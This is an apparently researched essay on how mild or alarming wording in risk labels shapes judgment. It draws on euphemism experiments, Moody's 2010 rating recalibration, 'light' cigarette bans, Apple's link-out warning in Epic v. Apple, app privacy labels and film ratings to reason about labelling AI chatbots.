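Reactance is a reason to avoid strong words, but mild words can make readers judge too leniently. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) asked 1,906 Americans to evaluate actions described in either agreeable or disagreeable terms, such as working at "a meat processing plant" or "a slaughterhouse". Participants approved more of actions described in milder terms, for example "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture".

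Using milder terms does little harm to a speaker's reputation. In Kara-Yakoubian's (2021) *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, participants considered both kinds of description largely honest and rated people who used them as much more moral and trustworthy than liars. This doesn't show that readers trust a euphemism as much as plain speech, because the comparison was with liars. The speakers were also strangers with no known interests, while many readers know who funds an AI rater. Still, the result matters for the models of paid ratings in which fear of exposure keeps a rater honest, because a rater has much less to fear from choosing a mild but true word than from lying.

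When Walker and colleagues gave participants factual information about the events, the choice of term had less influence, but still some. The order in which people see the label and the facts may also matter. *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* describes experiments with 3,081 people in which mild labels for bribery and fraud made the acts seem less serious and reduced the wish to punish them. Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026) note in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* that this influence persisted even after participants read accurate accounts of what had happened. A rater that puts a mild word in the headline and the findings in a report below it therefore can't rely on the findings to correct the first impression.

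Gorodnicheva and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 38 people rated misconduct as less severe when the description used a softer word. But it is hard to soften a word without changing the facts it describes. "Conceal" is softer than "lie", for example, but a person can also conceal something by saying nothing. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore be reasonable. The difference may also be small. In a pretest with 50 other people, the average rating was 2.01 for the softer versions and 2.14 for the direct ones, on a scale from 1 to 3.

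*“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism* concludes that the phrase, which many people use to avoid the word "disability", doesn't soften anything. So a rater can't assume that a gentler name for its worst category will sound gentler to readers.

Whether loaded words damage trust depends partly on whether readers already agree with them. Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, compared political phrases such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security" with a neutral description of the same policy. People found a speaker who used their own side's phrase more trustworthy and open-minded than one who used the neutral description, but found a speaker who used the other side's phrase untrustworthy. If AI ratings work similarly, "Unacceptable" will raise the rater's standing among parents who already fear chatbots and lower it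 among parents who like them. Neutral wording would then lose the rater some trust among its supporters but keep opponents listening.

### When neutral wording helps and when it softens

Bushman's information label and a euphemism such as "enhanced interrogation" both avoid alarm, but the cheese label gave readers a number without lecturing them, while the euphemism obscures what happened. A label such as "Level 5" also gives no details, so the success of information labels is weak evidence for it. Bushman's results better support a sentence such as "failed to mention a crisis resource in 26% of cases where psychiatrists wanted one".

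Such a sentence works best when readers already know the consequences of what it reports. Bushman limited his conclusion to credible, familiar risks, and his students had probably all heard that fat is bad for the heart. Few parents know how much a missing hotline number matters, so adding the consequence or a judgment may be justified here even if it causes some reactance.

Reactance is a bigger danger than softening when a prominent label is meant to restrain its reader, especially a young one. A 2003 review that Gosselt and colleagues summarize found that restrictive ratings attracted people from about age 8 to 22, and the effect was concentrated in males (0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.003 in females). The greater danger is softening when readers see the word without the details and decide for someone else, as parents and school officials often do.

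Parents and teenagers both see a chatbot's rating. "Not recommended for minors" may be what a parent needs, but it may also make the chatbot more interesting to a 15-year-old. A rater could reduce this conflict by showing its judgment where adults choose products and giving a plain description with numbers where teenagers will see it.

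## Bond ratings and cigarette names that changed while the risk did not

Most participants in the experiments had little to lose by misreading a label. Bond investors and smokers have more at stake, and both have seen a product's label change while the product stayed the same.

A credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's, one of the three main agencies that rate American local governments, uses a scale that runs from Aaa, the safest, through Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B, Caa and Ca to C. It divides most of these grades into 1, 2 and 3, so Aa1 is one step, or notch, above Aa2. Investors call bonds rated Baa3 or higher "investment grade" and the rest "speculative". A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price. Buyers want a higher yield from a borrower they consider riskier.

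### Moody's changes its scale

Until 2010, Moody's used the same letters for two different measurements. For companies and national governments, a letter reflected expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the share of their money that lenders would then lose. For American states, cities and school districts, it reflected "distance to distress", or how close a government was to needing a rescue from a higher level of government. Some cities get into financial difficulty, but they can raise taxes and very rarely default. An A-rated city was therefore usually a safer borrower than an A-rated company.

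Moody's (2010) announced in March that it would move municipal ratings to its global scale because more investors were buying both municipal bonds and bonds rated on the global scale, and wanted to compare them. It switched about 70,000 ratings in stages between April 16 and May 10. The table shows the conversion for general obligation bonds, which a government backs with its general power to tax.

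| Old letter | New letter |
|---|---|
| Aaa | Aaa |
| Aa1 | Aaa, or Aa1 if the outlook was negative |
| Aa2 | Aa1 |
| Aa3 | Aa2 |
| A1 | Aa2 |
| A2 | Aa3 |
| A3 | A1 |
| Baa1 | A1 |
| Baa2 | A2 |
| Baa3 | A3 or Baa1 |
| Ba1 and below | No change |

Boston's rating rose to Aaa this way (Boston Municipal Research Bureau, 2010). Bonds for housing, hospitals and private universities mostly kept their ratings because Moody's considered them already in line with the global scale. Researchers later used these bonds as a comparison group.

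The new scale was also coarser for cities. It had eight investment grades instead of ten, and investors could no longer tell from the rating whether a city had been Aa3 or A1 on the old scale. *Disclosure quality and Competition for capital* (Cheng, Cuny and Xue, 2019) cites research by Tang and Li showing that price dispersion rose as the number of grades fell.

Moody's took several steps to prevent a misunderstanding. It wrote that the recalibration did not reflect "an improvement in credit quality", excluded the new ratings from its count of upgrades, and marked them "change in scale" in each bond's history. In *Frequently Asked Questions About The Recalibration Of U.S. Municipal Ratings* (2010), it answered "Yes" when asked whether the ratings now meant something different, and described its opinions as "translated from one rating scale to another". An investor who understood this and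 already knew how rarely cities default had no reason to pay more for a bond because its rating had changed.

The new ratings looked odd because, as Governing's *A Facelift for Muni Bonds* (2010) pointed out, they rose during the worst financial trouble that states and cities had faced in decades. Lawyers were also unsure how to treat them. Governments issuing bonds often have to tell investors about "material events", and Foley & Lardner's *Municipal Securities Issuers May Need to File Material Event Notices* advised them to consider whether a new rating was one. Moody's left that decision to the issuers.

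### What investors and local governments did

Investors responded as if the risk had fallen. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit ratings and the cost of municipal financing*, compared bonds whose ratings Moody's had raised with bonds whose ratings it had not changed. The upgrades covered more than $1.3 trillion of debt. Yields on the upgraded bonds fell relative to the others, especially for bonds likely to be held by small investors and bonds from governments that published little about their finances.

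Cornaggia and colleagues tested the main alternative explanations for the drop in yields, which Houben (2019) lists in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing (Digest summary)*. Upgraded bonds might have become easier to trade, demand for certain governments' bonds might have shifted, the borrowers' finances might have improved, or the two groups might already have been diverging. None of these explained the drop, and bonds upgraded by more notches had larger drops in yield. The researchers found little support for the usual regulatory explanation, that banks and insurers need highly rated bonds to satisfy their supervisors.

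The price gains were modest. Drawing on the same research, Cunha, Ferreira and Silva report in *Can Credit Rating Agencies Affect Election Outcomes?* that bonds upgraded by one notch returned about half a percentage point more than expected, and bonds upgraded by two or three notches returned more.

Lower yields made borrowing cheaper for cities, and many borrowed more. Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, compared upgraded and non-upgraded local governments in the three years before and after the change. They also checked ratings from S&P, a rival agency that did not change its scale. If the upgraded cities had become safer, their S&P ratings should have risen too.

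| Outcome | Upgraded governments compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Moody's rating of new bonds | 0.51 notches higher |
| S&P's rating of the same bonds | No significant difference |
| Yield on new bonds | 0.10 percentage points lower |
| Size of new bond issues | 11% larger |
| Local government jobs | About 6% more |
| Private-sector jobs | About 3% more |
| Total wages and salaries | About 10% more |

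A yield 0.10 percentage points lower saves a city borrowing $50 million about $50,000 a year. The estimates in the last three rows come from comparisons between counties and are less certain than those in the first four. They describe the gap between a county where Moody's upgraded every issuer and one where it upgraded none, but few pairs of counties differ that much. Cunha and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in the share of upgraded governments, and a gap of that size implies a difference of only 0.6% in government jobs.

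The wage figure is probably too high. If total wages rose by 10% and jobs by about 3%, average pay must have risen 6% or 7% in counties that were just coming out of a deep recession. The private job gain also depends on the comparison group, and drops to about 1% among counties with bonds that Moody's rated. The gain in government jobs is more robust. Upgraded counties added government jobs in 2010 while the others kept losing them, although the others caught up somewhat later. In the published version, Adelino and colleagues (2017) estimate that each extra dollar of local spending raised local income by $1.90, and that each job cost $20,000 a year. Even if the true effects are half as large, Moody's changed how many people cities employed by changing the letter ratings it gave them.

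Voters responded too. Cunha and colleagues found that a 10-point increase in the share of upgraded governments in a county made the incumbent party's candidate more likely to win there, by 1.7% in Senate races and 5.5% in presidential ones. Presidents had no role in the new ratings, and the same candidates stood in every county. Part of this effect could come from the extra local spending, but some of it appeared in the year of the change, before spending could have had much effect.

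### Less disclosure, higher fees

American cities that sell bonds must keep publishing financial information afterwards, but the rule is weakly enforced, and nearly 40% of them filed nothing in 2009. Gillette, Samuels and Zhou (2020), in *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure*, found that upgraded cities published significantly less of this information after 2010 than cities whose ratings hadn't changed. They attribute this to investors asking fewer questions when they see a safer rating. The drop was larger where investors had previously relied more on the disclosures.

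Cities didn't cut back on disclosure if their underwriters, the banks that sell the bonds, knew them well, or if they received federal money, which brings direct enforcement of reporting rules. A good label therefore reduced disclosure only in cities without this outside pressure.

Competition had the opposite effect. *Disclosure and Competition for Capital* (Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared cities of similar size in the same state that had started with the same letter rating, some of which had then risen less than their peers. A city that fell one notch behind improved the amount and speed of its financial reporting by 13.2%. The effect disappeared among cities that didn't compete for the same investors. This finding and that of Gillette and colleagues can both hold, because Gillette and colleagues compared upgraded cities with unaffected ones rather than with their closest rivals.

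Cities pay for their own ratings, and Moody's and Fitch recalibrated theirs at about the same time. Beatty, Gillette and colleagues (2019), in *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?*, found that both agencies then charged higher fees and gained market share. The fee result covers only Texas and California, the only states with fee records. These findings fit models of paid ratings, in which customers prefer the agency that gives higher ratings. But those models assume the agency shades its opinion, whereas Moody's earned more after saying publicly that its opinion had not changed.

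### Did the letters tell investors anything?

Cornaggia and colleagues take their results as evidence that ratings still matter to investors. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* (2021) offers a rival explanation. Moody's had officially discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002, asked for public comments in March 2008, made further announcements that September and in February 2009, and published the conversion rules weeks before it changed any ratings. For most bonds, anyone could have worked out the new letter in advance. If investors had been using this information, prices should have moved when it came out. Prices moved on the days the letters changed, which suggests that investors were fixated on the letters.

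The two readings are closer than their authors suggest. Cornaggia and colleagues also say that some investors rely on ratings mechanically, and they want better disclosure for that reason. The remaining dispute is over whether investors learned anything from the new letter. Suppose a retired teacher owned bonds from an A-rated city and assumed they were as risky as bonds from an A-rated company. She was wrong, and the new Aa rating corrected her mistake even if she never learned why the rating had changed. A fund manager who had read the March announcement learned nothing new in April, and bond prices reflect the trades of both kinds of investor.

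Some investors had understood the old scale. Before 2010, when S&P rated a municipal bond lower than Moody's did, investors ignored S&P's rating, which makes sense if they knew that Moody's rated municipal bonds more strictly. Benson and Marks (2022) found in *The interest cost of split-rated municipal bonds before and after Moody's recalibration* that investors stopped ignoring it after the change.

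Averages for whole rating categories also suggest that investors remembered the old ratings. Kriz and Xiao (2017), in *The Impact of Rating Recalibration on Municipal Bond Yield Spreads*, tested the agencies' view that the recalibration would not affect yields. They found that the gap between municipal and risk-free yields widened by about 0.15 percentage points in the Aaa, Aa and A categories. This is compatible with the fall in yields on upgraded bonds. Suppose old Aa bonds paid 3.0% and old A bonds 3.5%, and Moody's moved enough A bonds up to make half of the new Aa group. If investors ignored the new ratings completely, the average Aa yield would rise to 3.25%. If they paid a little more for the promoted bonds, those bonds' yields would fall, and the Aa average would still rise, but by slightly less. George Friedlander, a strategist quoted in The Bond Buyer's *A New Crimp in Curve Calculations*,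 had expected yields in the top categories to rise by about 0.05 percentage points.

Investors can be slow to react to a rating change even when it reflects a real increase in risk. Many municipal bonds carried insurance from companies that promised to pay if the city couldn't, and several of those insurers lost their Aaa ratings in the financial crisis. Hund (2018) found that investors marked down the value of the insurance only after a significant delay, with institutions slightly faster than individuals.

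Whether the 2010 change hid risk depends on whether the old or new ratings were more accurate. According to Moody's evidence, cities defaulted less often than companies with the same rating, so the old municipal scale made cities look riskier than they were to anyone comparing the two. Cornaggia and colleagues conservatively estimate that this had cost local governments an extra $1 billion in interest. On that evidence, the recalibration removed an exaggeration. But the new ratings came with the same caveat for every city in a group, and a buyer who took Aa to mean that a particular city had improved during the recession was misled, even though the change was accurate on average.

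### Finer letters in 1982 and first letters in 1909

Moody's had changed its scale once before without any change in the borrowers. In 1982 it split its broad letter grades for companies into numbered steps, so an A-rated company became A1, A2 or A3. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, used this change as a test. Moody's gave no warning and changed all the ratings at once, so investors couldn't have priced in the new numbers beforehand.

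When a company's new rating number was better than expected, its bonds rose in value and its shares fell, and the reverse happened when the number was worse. The total value of the company didn't change.

Good news about a company's risk can hurt its shareholders. Suppose a company owes lenders 100 and its assets will be worth either 60 or 140, with equal chances. Lenders get 60 in the bad case and 100 in the good one, an average of 80. Shareholders get what is left, 0 or 40, an average of 20. If investors then learn that the assets will instead be worth 80 or 120, again with equal chances, lenders average 90 and shareholders only 10. The company is still worth 100 on average, but the lower risk has moved value from shareholders, who gain from the good outcomes, to lenders, who suffer from the bad ones.

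Option prices support the same conclusion. They reflect how much investors expect a share price to swing, and expected swings shrank for companies with better-than-expected numbers. Investors were therefore treating the finer rating as news about risk, which a more precise vocabulary should provide. In 2010 investors got a less precise vocabulary and no news about any borrower.

Bernstein and colleagues object that modern rating changes can't isolate the effect of new information, because regulators and fund rules refer to the letter ratings. A bond that moves closer to speculative grade may lose buyers even if nobody has learned anything about it. This is a fair criticism of the 1982 study's bond price results, but it explains the option price results less well, since a rule about which bonds a bank may hold gives investors no reason to expect calmer share prices.

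Bernstein and colleagues avoid this problem in their own study of the 1909 railroad ratings, which no rule referred to. Bonds whose yields rose after a disappointing letter grade had moved in step with other bonds of the same grade until John Moody's book appeared. Moody had sold manuals of the underlying accounts for years, and a 1906 volume of his had explained how to judge a bond's risk, but the letters still added something. Within months, newspapers were printing tables of bonds that shared a letter and recommending trades based on the differences in their yields. So investors began treating bonds with the same grade as equally safe, including ones they had priced differently before. Railroads with well-known bankers on their boards were hardly affected by a bad grade, probably because investors already had another reason to trust them.

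### "Light" and "mild" cigarettes

For a long time manufacturers sold some cigarettes as "light", "mild" or "low tar". Many of these cigarettes did measure lower in tar when a machine smoked them, because small holes in the filter let in air. But *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* explains that many smokers covered the holes with their fingers, inhaled more deeply or smoked more cigarettes a day, and ended up with as much tar as before. Researchers found no significant benefit for lung cancer, heart disease or chronic lung disease.

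"Light" cigarettes are a clear case of an accurate word disguising risk. The word described a real measurement, and smokers worried about their health bought light cigarettes as an alternative to quitting. *What do we know about the effects of exposure to ‘Low alcohol’*, a 2017 systematic review, describes a study in which 397 smokers saw two packs of the same brand, one marked "Light" and one "Full flavour". When asked which they would buy, 62% picked the "Light" one.

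Governments responded by banning the words, the United States in a 2009 law that took effect for these terms in 2010 and South Korea in 2015. *The policy implementation playbook*, a 2026 review of how the industry reacts to new rules, describes companies replacing the banned words with color names, such as blue and gold, and leaving the rest of the pack unchanged. Others chose "smooth", "subtle" or "superfine". Some sold transitional packs with a notice on the wrapper or a leaflet inside telling smokers about the coming change, so that they could find their usual cigarettes under the new name.

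The bans seem to have had little effect on smoking. The 2017 review covers two studies of smokers before and after a national ban. One found no difference in how much people smoked or whether they quit. In the other, fewer people smoked "light" cigarettes after the ban, but the share smoking regular ones rose by a comparable amount. Some smokers may have switched, or they may have kept buying the same cigarettes and stopped calling them light. Either way, there was no sign of people quitting. A small benefit remains possible, because there were only two studies and neither included a comparison country.

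*Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* concludes from the experience of other countries that bans on words such as "light" also had limited effects on what smokers believed, at least partly because pack colors still signaled the old strengths. Smokers also take smoothness as a sign of less harm, and air from the filter holes makes the smoke feel smoother. For this reason, *The importance of the belief that "light" cigarettes are smoother* argues that Korea's ban on the words would probably not be enough, and that governments should also ban the holes.

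New reassuring words replaced the old ones. American law still allowed "organic" on cigarettes, and one fast-growing brand kept "natural" in its name. Some consumers took these terms to mean less harmful, according to *Interest in “organic,” “natural,” and “additive-free” cigarettes after hearing about toxic chemicals*, although no cigarette is safer than any other. *A descriptive content analysis of greenwashing tactics used in US cigarette advertisements* reports that after regulators acted against "natural" and "additive-free", the two companies concerned switched to phrases such as "earth-friendly" and "tobacco and water".

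### What carries over to AI labels

Moody's kept its rating vocabulary but moved borrowers into new categories, and investors acted on the change. The tobacco bans removed words from cigarette names, but companies kept the same categories under other names, and smokers mostly did not act on the change. This fits the view that a label's category matters more than its wording, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because smokers, unlike investors, are addicted to the product.

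The cigarette case suggests where a wording rule for AI would fail. If a law stopped developers from calling a chatbot "safe", they could sell it with a green shield, or as an edition "for families" or "for teens", and parents would probably still conclude that it was safe. A product can also feel safe in use, as a smooth cigarette does. A chatbot that is polite and refuses a few obviously dangerous requests may reassure a parent more than any word on the download page.

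An AI rater that changes its scale should expect readers to miss the explanation. Prices moved when Moody's changed its scale, even though its readers were specialists who had years of notice and a published table of old and new letters. AILuminate's grades can shift without any change in a chatbot whenever MLCommons updates the reference system, and few parents will know when that happens. Moody's printed a notation beside recalibrated ratings during the changeover and put the words "change in scale" in each bond's rating history, where a casual reader might not look. An AI rater could show the old and new grades side by side on the label.

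Parents, like the small investors who reacted most in 2010, know little about the product besides its label. Given the disclosure result, a developer whose grade improves may also publish less about its testing if customers rely on the grade and stop asking for details, unless a regulator or a large buyer, such as a school district, keeps demanding them.

The size of these effects is a poor guide to how much AI risk labels change behavior. A bond's yield can move by a tenth of a point, but a parent either allows a chatbot or doesn't, so a small shift in beliefs changes the decision only for the few parents who were undecided.

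The largest difference between bond ratings and AI risk labels is that someone can check a bond rating. When Moody's decided that its municipal ratings were too harsh, it had records of defaults going back to 1970, and anyone who disagreed could compare the ratings with market prices. AI systems have no comparable count of harms and no price that reflects their risk. If a rater moved a hundred chatbots up a grade and announced that nothing about them had changed, outsiders would have no record to show whether the new grades corrected an exaggeration or hid a danger.

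## Warnings and age ratings in app stores and film

Moody's publicly explained why it changed its letters. Companies that write warnings seldom explain their wording, so outsiders usually have to guess whether the author meant a phrase to inform readers or steer them. But when Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple, the judge made Apple hand over the messages in which its staff drafted a warning.

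### The warning Apple wrote

Apple normally takes a 30% commission on digital goods sold inside iPhone apps, and it used to forbid developers to direct customers to other ways to pay. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to stop prohibiting buttons, links and other "calls to action" that did this. Apple's last appeal failed on January 16, 2024, and that day it began to allow such links, but with conditions. It charged a 27% commission on purchases made within seven days of a user following a link, limited the link's text to five templates, and showed a warning every time a user tapped a link.

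*Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (Smith, 2025), an opinion from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, describes a full-screen warning to Apple's App Store users. In large, bold type, the warning stated that they were "about to go to an external website" and that Apple accepted no responsibility for the privacy or security of anything they bought there. Further text stated that the developer would manage any account or purchase, that users could not pay with the method stored in their App Store account or request a refund through the App Store, and that Apple could not check the developer's prices and special offers.

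Nearly every sentence on that screen is purely descriptive. None calls the website unsafe or advises the user to turn back, so a rule against evaluative words would probably have allowed all of the text.

Apple's internal messages show what its staff expected the text to do. Gonzalez Rogers's contempt order, which Apple (2026) reprinted in the appendix to its Supreme Court petition, quotes them at length. In November 2021 the team had three designs: a link straight to the website, a small pop-up and a full-screen takeover. Apple eventually chose the takeover. One designer, Onak, proposed "external website" because it "sounds scary, so execs will love it." A colleague suggested making the screen "even worse" by naming the developer instead of the more recognizable app. Someone replied "ooh - keep going", and the final version named the developer.

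The team was also preparing similar screens for the Netherlands and Japan. In March 2022 an employee complained that one draft "feels safe", and wanted users to feel that Apple was sending them "into the great wide open." Onak liked adding the word "out" because it "raises questions and hesitancy". None of these words is alarming on its own, but the designers picked them because they expected them to alarm users in context.

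Senior executives also edited the text. In January 2022 Phil Schiller, then in charge of the App Store, objected to a headline and a default button that said "continue", because Apple could not verify that anything on the web was private and secure. In June 2023 the chief executive, Tim Cook, asked for a reference to Apple's privacy and security standards. The team then replaced "You will no longer be transacting with Apple" with the sentence disclaiming responsibility for privacy and security. Both sentences are accurate, but only the second suggests that something could go wrong.

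Onak testified that "scary" is a term of art among interface writers for "raising awareness and caution and grabbing the user's attention." Gonzalez Rogers did not believe him and found that the designers had used the word in its ordinary sense and wanted to deter as many people as possible from completing a purchase.

### What the courts accepted as neutral

In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt. Her new order barred Apple from interfering with a user's choice to leave an app, except by showing "a neutral message" that the user was going to a third party's site. The Ninth Circuit upheld that rule on December 11, 2025.

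Neither court supplied an approved text or defined exactly which wording is "neutral," but their reasoning suggests that the message may tell users they are leaving, as long as it isn't designed to keep them from doing so. Smith's opinion relies mostly on the internal messages as proof that Apple had designed the screen to stop purchases. It also notes that Apple required no warning when an app sold physical goods through an outside payment service. Gonzalez Rogers also compared the warning's size with that of Apple's prompts about apps that track users, which covered less than half the screen.

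The Ninth Circuit's ruling did not depend on any sentence in the warning being false. Apple argued that it had adopted the restrictions to protect privacy and security. Smith answered that its reasons were irrelevant to contempt because Apple had to obey the injunction regardless, and he saw no clear error in the finding that those reasons were a pretext. Part of the warning still has some merit, since a user who pays elsewhere loses Apple's help with refunds and may want to know that.

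The two courts state the rule slightly differently. The order seems to forbid every message that isn't neutral, while Smith reads it as banning only messages "that would effectively prohibit linked-out purchases." A slightly discouraging sentence that put off one customer in fifty might violate the order as written but not as Smith reads it.

For buttons and links, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit gave a test that designers can apply. Developers may make their own payment option as prominent as Apple's, but Apple may stop them from making it more prominent. Tone is harder to compare than size, font or placement, which may be why the courts relied so heavily on the chat logs. A company that wrote the same screen without leaving written jokes about it would have been much harder to catch.

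AI developers have the opposite incentive from Apple, which protects its commission when a payment warning frightens people. A frightening chatbot warning drives users away, so a developer told to display a neutral notice about its own chatbot would have reason to choose the calmest accurate phrase. Its drafts and messages would again be the best evidence that it had done so.

### Separating the words from the fee

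Apple knew its terms would attract few developers. By the May 2024 hearing, only 34 of roughly 136,000 developers had applied to use links, and 17 of those had never sold anything inside their apps. These figures are strong evidence that the program as a whole failed, but very weak evidence about the warning's effect.

The fee alone could have produced that result. Suppose a customer spends $10 and an outside payment service charges 5%. The developer keeps $7.00 if the customer pays through Apple and $6.80 if the customer pays through a link, after the 27% commission and the payment charge. The developer therefore earns less by linking even if every customer ignores the warning. The warning's wording would matter to the developer's decision only without the commission. The developer would then keep $9.50 and earn more by linking unless more than about 26% of the customers who tapped the link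 gave up.

Apple made a similar calculation. It worked out how much "breakage", its word for customers dropping out during a purchase, would make linking unprofitable. But breakage had several causes, because Apple also made developers use fixed web addresses that couldn't log a customer in automatically and kept links off the pages where users compare prices. One member of the design team wrote that having to find a card and type in its details would be reason enough not to bother.

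Smith attributes the low uptake to the fee, writing in a footnote that the 27% commission violated the injunction because it was prohibitive and kept developers away. He also concludes that nobody can quantify how many developers or purchases were lost because of Apple's conduct. Almost no apps offered links, so almost no American users can have seen the screen, and it had little chance to change behavior.

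Apple had once considered two separate proposals, one that restricted links but charged no commission and another that charged a 27% commission with few restrictions. It instead adopted the restrictions and the commission together, and the contempt order banned both at once. If Apple had tried the first proposal for a few months, outsiders might have learned what the restrictions did by themselves, though not what the wording alone did.

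### The case at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court agreed on June 30, 2026 to hear Apple's appeal in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc.* (2026). The question is whether a court may hold a company in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text doesn't mention the conduct, not whether the screen was neutral. Epic Games (2026) argues that Apple violated the text itself. Apple's *Reply Brief for Petitioner* concentrates on the commission, which the injunction never mentions, and gives the design restrictions one footnote.

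That footnote matters for the warning screen. The Ninth Circuit assumed without deciding that the screen complied with the letter of the injunction, but condemned it as an attempt to defeat the injunction's purpose. If the justices hold that only the letter of the injunction counts, Apple says the lower courts must also reconsider their findings about the screen's design. Such a ruling wouldn't settle whether a judge may demand neutral wording. Apple itself argues that a judge can modify an injunction to stop a new tactic, and the modified injunction could explicitly require neutral wording.

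The federal government filed a brief in September. *DoJ urges SCOTUS to reverse contempt ruling over App Store commission* (Mendes, 2026) reported that the brief asked for a reversal, while *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (AppleInsider, 2026) described it as taking neither side but rejecting the "spirit" standard. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reported that 32 states and the District of Columbia backed Epic in November, as did Spotify and Microsoft. The justices will hear the case on January 11, 2027.

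The fee is also unsettled. The Ninth Circuit struck down the total ban on commissions as too punitive and left Gonzalez Rogers to work out a reasonable commission. Apple was charging nothing on linked purchases in April 2026, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *Apple Granted Stay Over External Purchase Fee* (2026). Apple proposed 15% in August, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*.

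### Privacy labels that developers fill in themselves

Apple's warning used mostly accurate sentences to frighten people. Privacy labels in app stores, by contrast, use calm, standardized wording, but their claims are often wrong.

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, under fixed headings such as "Data Used to Track You" and "Data Not Collected". In 2022, Google added a similar "Data safety" section to its Play store, which developers also fill in themselves.

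Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, compared apps' privacy labels with the data the apps sent. They opened 1,687 apps from Apple's German App Store without interacting with them and recorded the outgoing data. At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, because apps send less data when nobody logs in or uses them.

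*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) found that the most reassuring label, which declares that an app collects no data, was especially unreliable. About 80% of apps with this label contained at least one tracking library, which is ready-made code that can send data about users to another company. Apps don't always use the libraries they contain, but more than two-thirds of the apps with this label contacted a known tracking domain the first time they ran.

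Mozilla's *See No Evil* (2023) compared the Google Play labels of 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. Google objected that a company's policy may cover many products while a label covers one app. The objection is reasonable, and Mozilla also compared two statements by the same developer without testing either. The German traffic study is therefore better evidence that labels are false.

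Honest developers can also file false labels. In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022), Li, Reiman and colleagues watched 12 iPhone developers fill in privacy labels and found that they misread Apple's definitions and overlooked data collected by other companies' code. Apple's form gives "tracking" and "linked" technical meanings, which developers can misunderstand.

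Honest labels may also reduce downloads. Bian, Ma and Tang (2021), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared the iPhone version of each app with its Android version, which had no label at the time. After the label appeared, weekly downloads of the average iPhone app fell 14% relative to its Android version, and the drop was larger for apps that collected more data. Apple changed other privacy rules at around the same time, so the labels may not explain the whole drop. Still, if users avoid apps that disclose data collection and nobody checks the disclosures, developers gain by declaring too little. A self-reported safety label for chatbots would create the same incentive, and restricting the label to neutral terms would not remove it.

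### Film ratings that changed their names or their contents

In the United States, a board run by the film studios' trade association watches each film submitted to it and assigns a rating, rather than relying on the producer's description of its content.

When the American film rating system began in 1968, its strictest category was X. The Motion Picture Association of America had not trademarked X, so makers of pornography put it on their own films, and many newspapers and theaters began to refuse X-rated films. In 1990 the association replaced X with NC-17, which it trademarked and which also barred children. Many theaters, newspapers and video stores still refused the films. *Showgirls* (1995), which had the widest release of any NC-17 film, earned about $20 million in American theaters, less than half of what it cost to make. Terrible reviews explain some of that, but the new name clearly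 didn't end the stigma, much as new color names on cigarette packs didn't change which cigarettes smokers thought were mild.

Other categories kept their names while their contents changed. Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues (2013), in *Gun Violence Trends in Movies*, counted violent scenes in top-selling films and found that gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, the year after that rating appeared. By 2012, PG-13 films contained at least as much gun violence as R-rated films. Thompson and Yokota (2004), in *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films*, had already reported a similar drift across several categories between 1992 and 2003. For parents who relied on what PG-13 meant in 1985, this was risk laundering without any change of wording, because they would have underestimated the gun violence in a PG-13 film in 2012.

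Studios have a commercial reason to push for a milder rating. An R rating keeps out unaccompanied teenagers, and De Vany and Walls (2002), in *Does Hollywood Make Too Many R-Rated Movies?*, found that R-rated films were less likely to succeed commercially than films with milder ratings. This comparison can't establish how much a given film would gain from a milder rating, because R-rated films also differ in subject and audience.

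The evidence is better on whether ratings keep children out. The US Federal Trade Commission repeatedly sent 13- to 16-year-olds to buy restricted products without a parent. In 2000, 85% of them managed to buy a video game rated M, for players 17 and older. In 2013, 13% did. The share who got into R-rated films fell from 46% to 24%. The letters M and R did not change, so better wording can't explain the improvement. Stores and theaters had become stricter about checking ages, partly under pressure from the commission. The test covered sales at a counter, and a teenager could still watch or play at a friend's house.

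### Age ratings for chatbots

App stores use age categories, as film ratings do, and rely on self-reporting, as privacy labels do. A developer answers a questionnaire about violence, sexual content and similar matters, and the store converts the answers into an age rating. Google uses an international questionnaire that produces a different rating for each region, while Apple has its own scale.

Apple revised that scale in July 2025, keeping 4+ and 9+ and replacing 12+ and 17+ with 13+, 16+ and 18+. It also gave developers until the end of January 2026 to answer new questions, and told them to include the output of AI assistants and chatbots when reporting how often sensitive content appears. Parents can now distinguish apps meant for 16-year-olds from apps meant for adults, which the single 17+ category didn't allow. As with the Moody's recalibration, an app's rating could rise from 12+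 to 13+ without the app changing or becoming riskier.

The questionnaire works poorly for chatbots. A film board sees the same film as the audience, but a chatbot's replies depend on what the user types, so two users of one app can see very different content. A developer who is asked how often sexual material appears has to decide whether to count ordinary conversations or those in which users try to provoke it.

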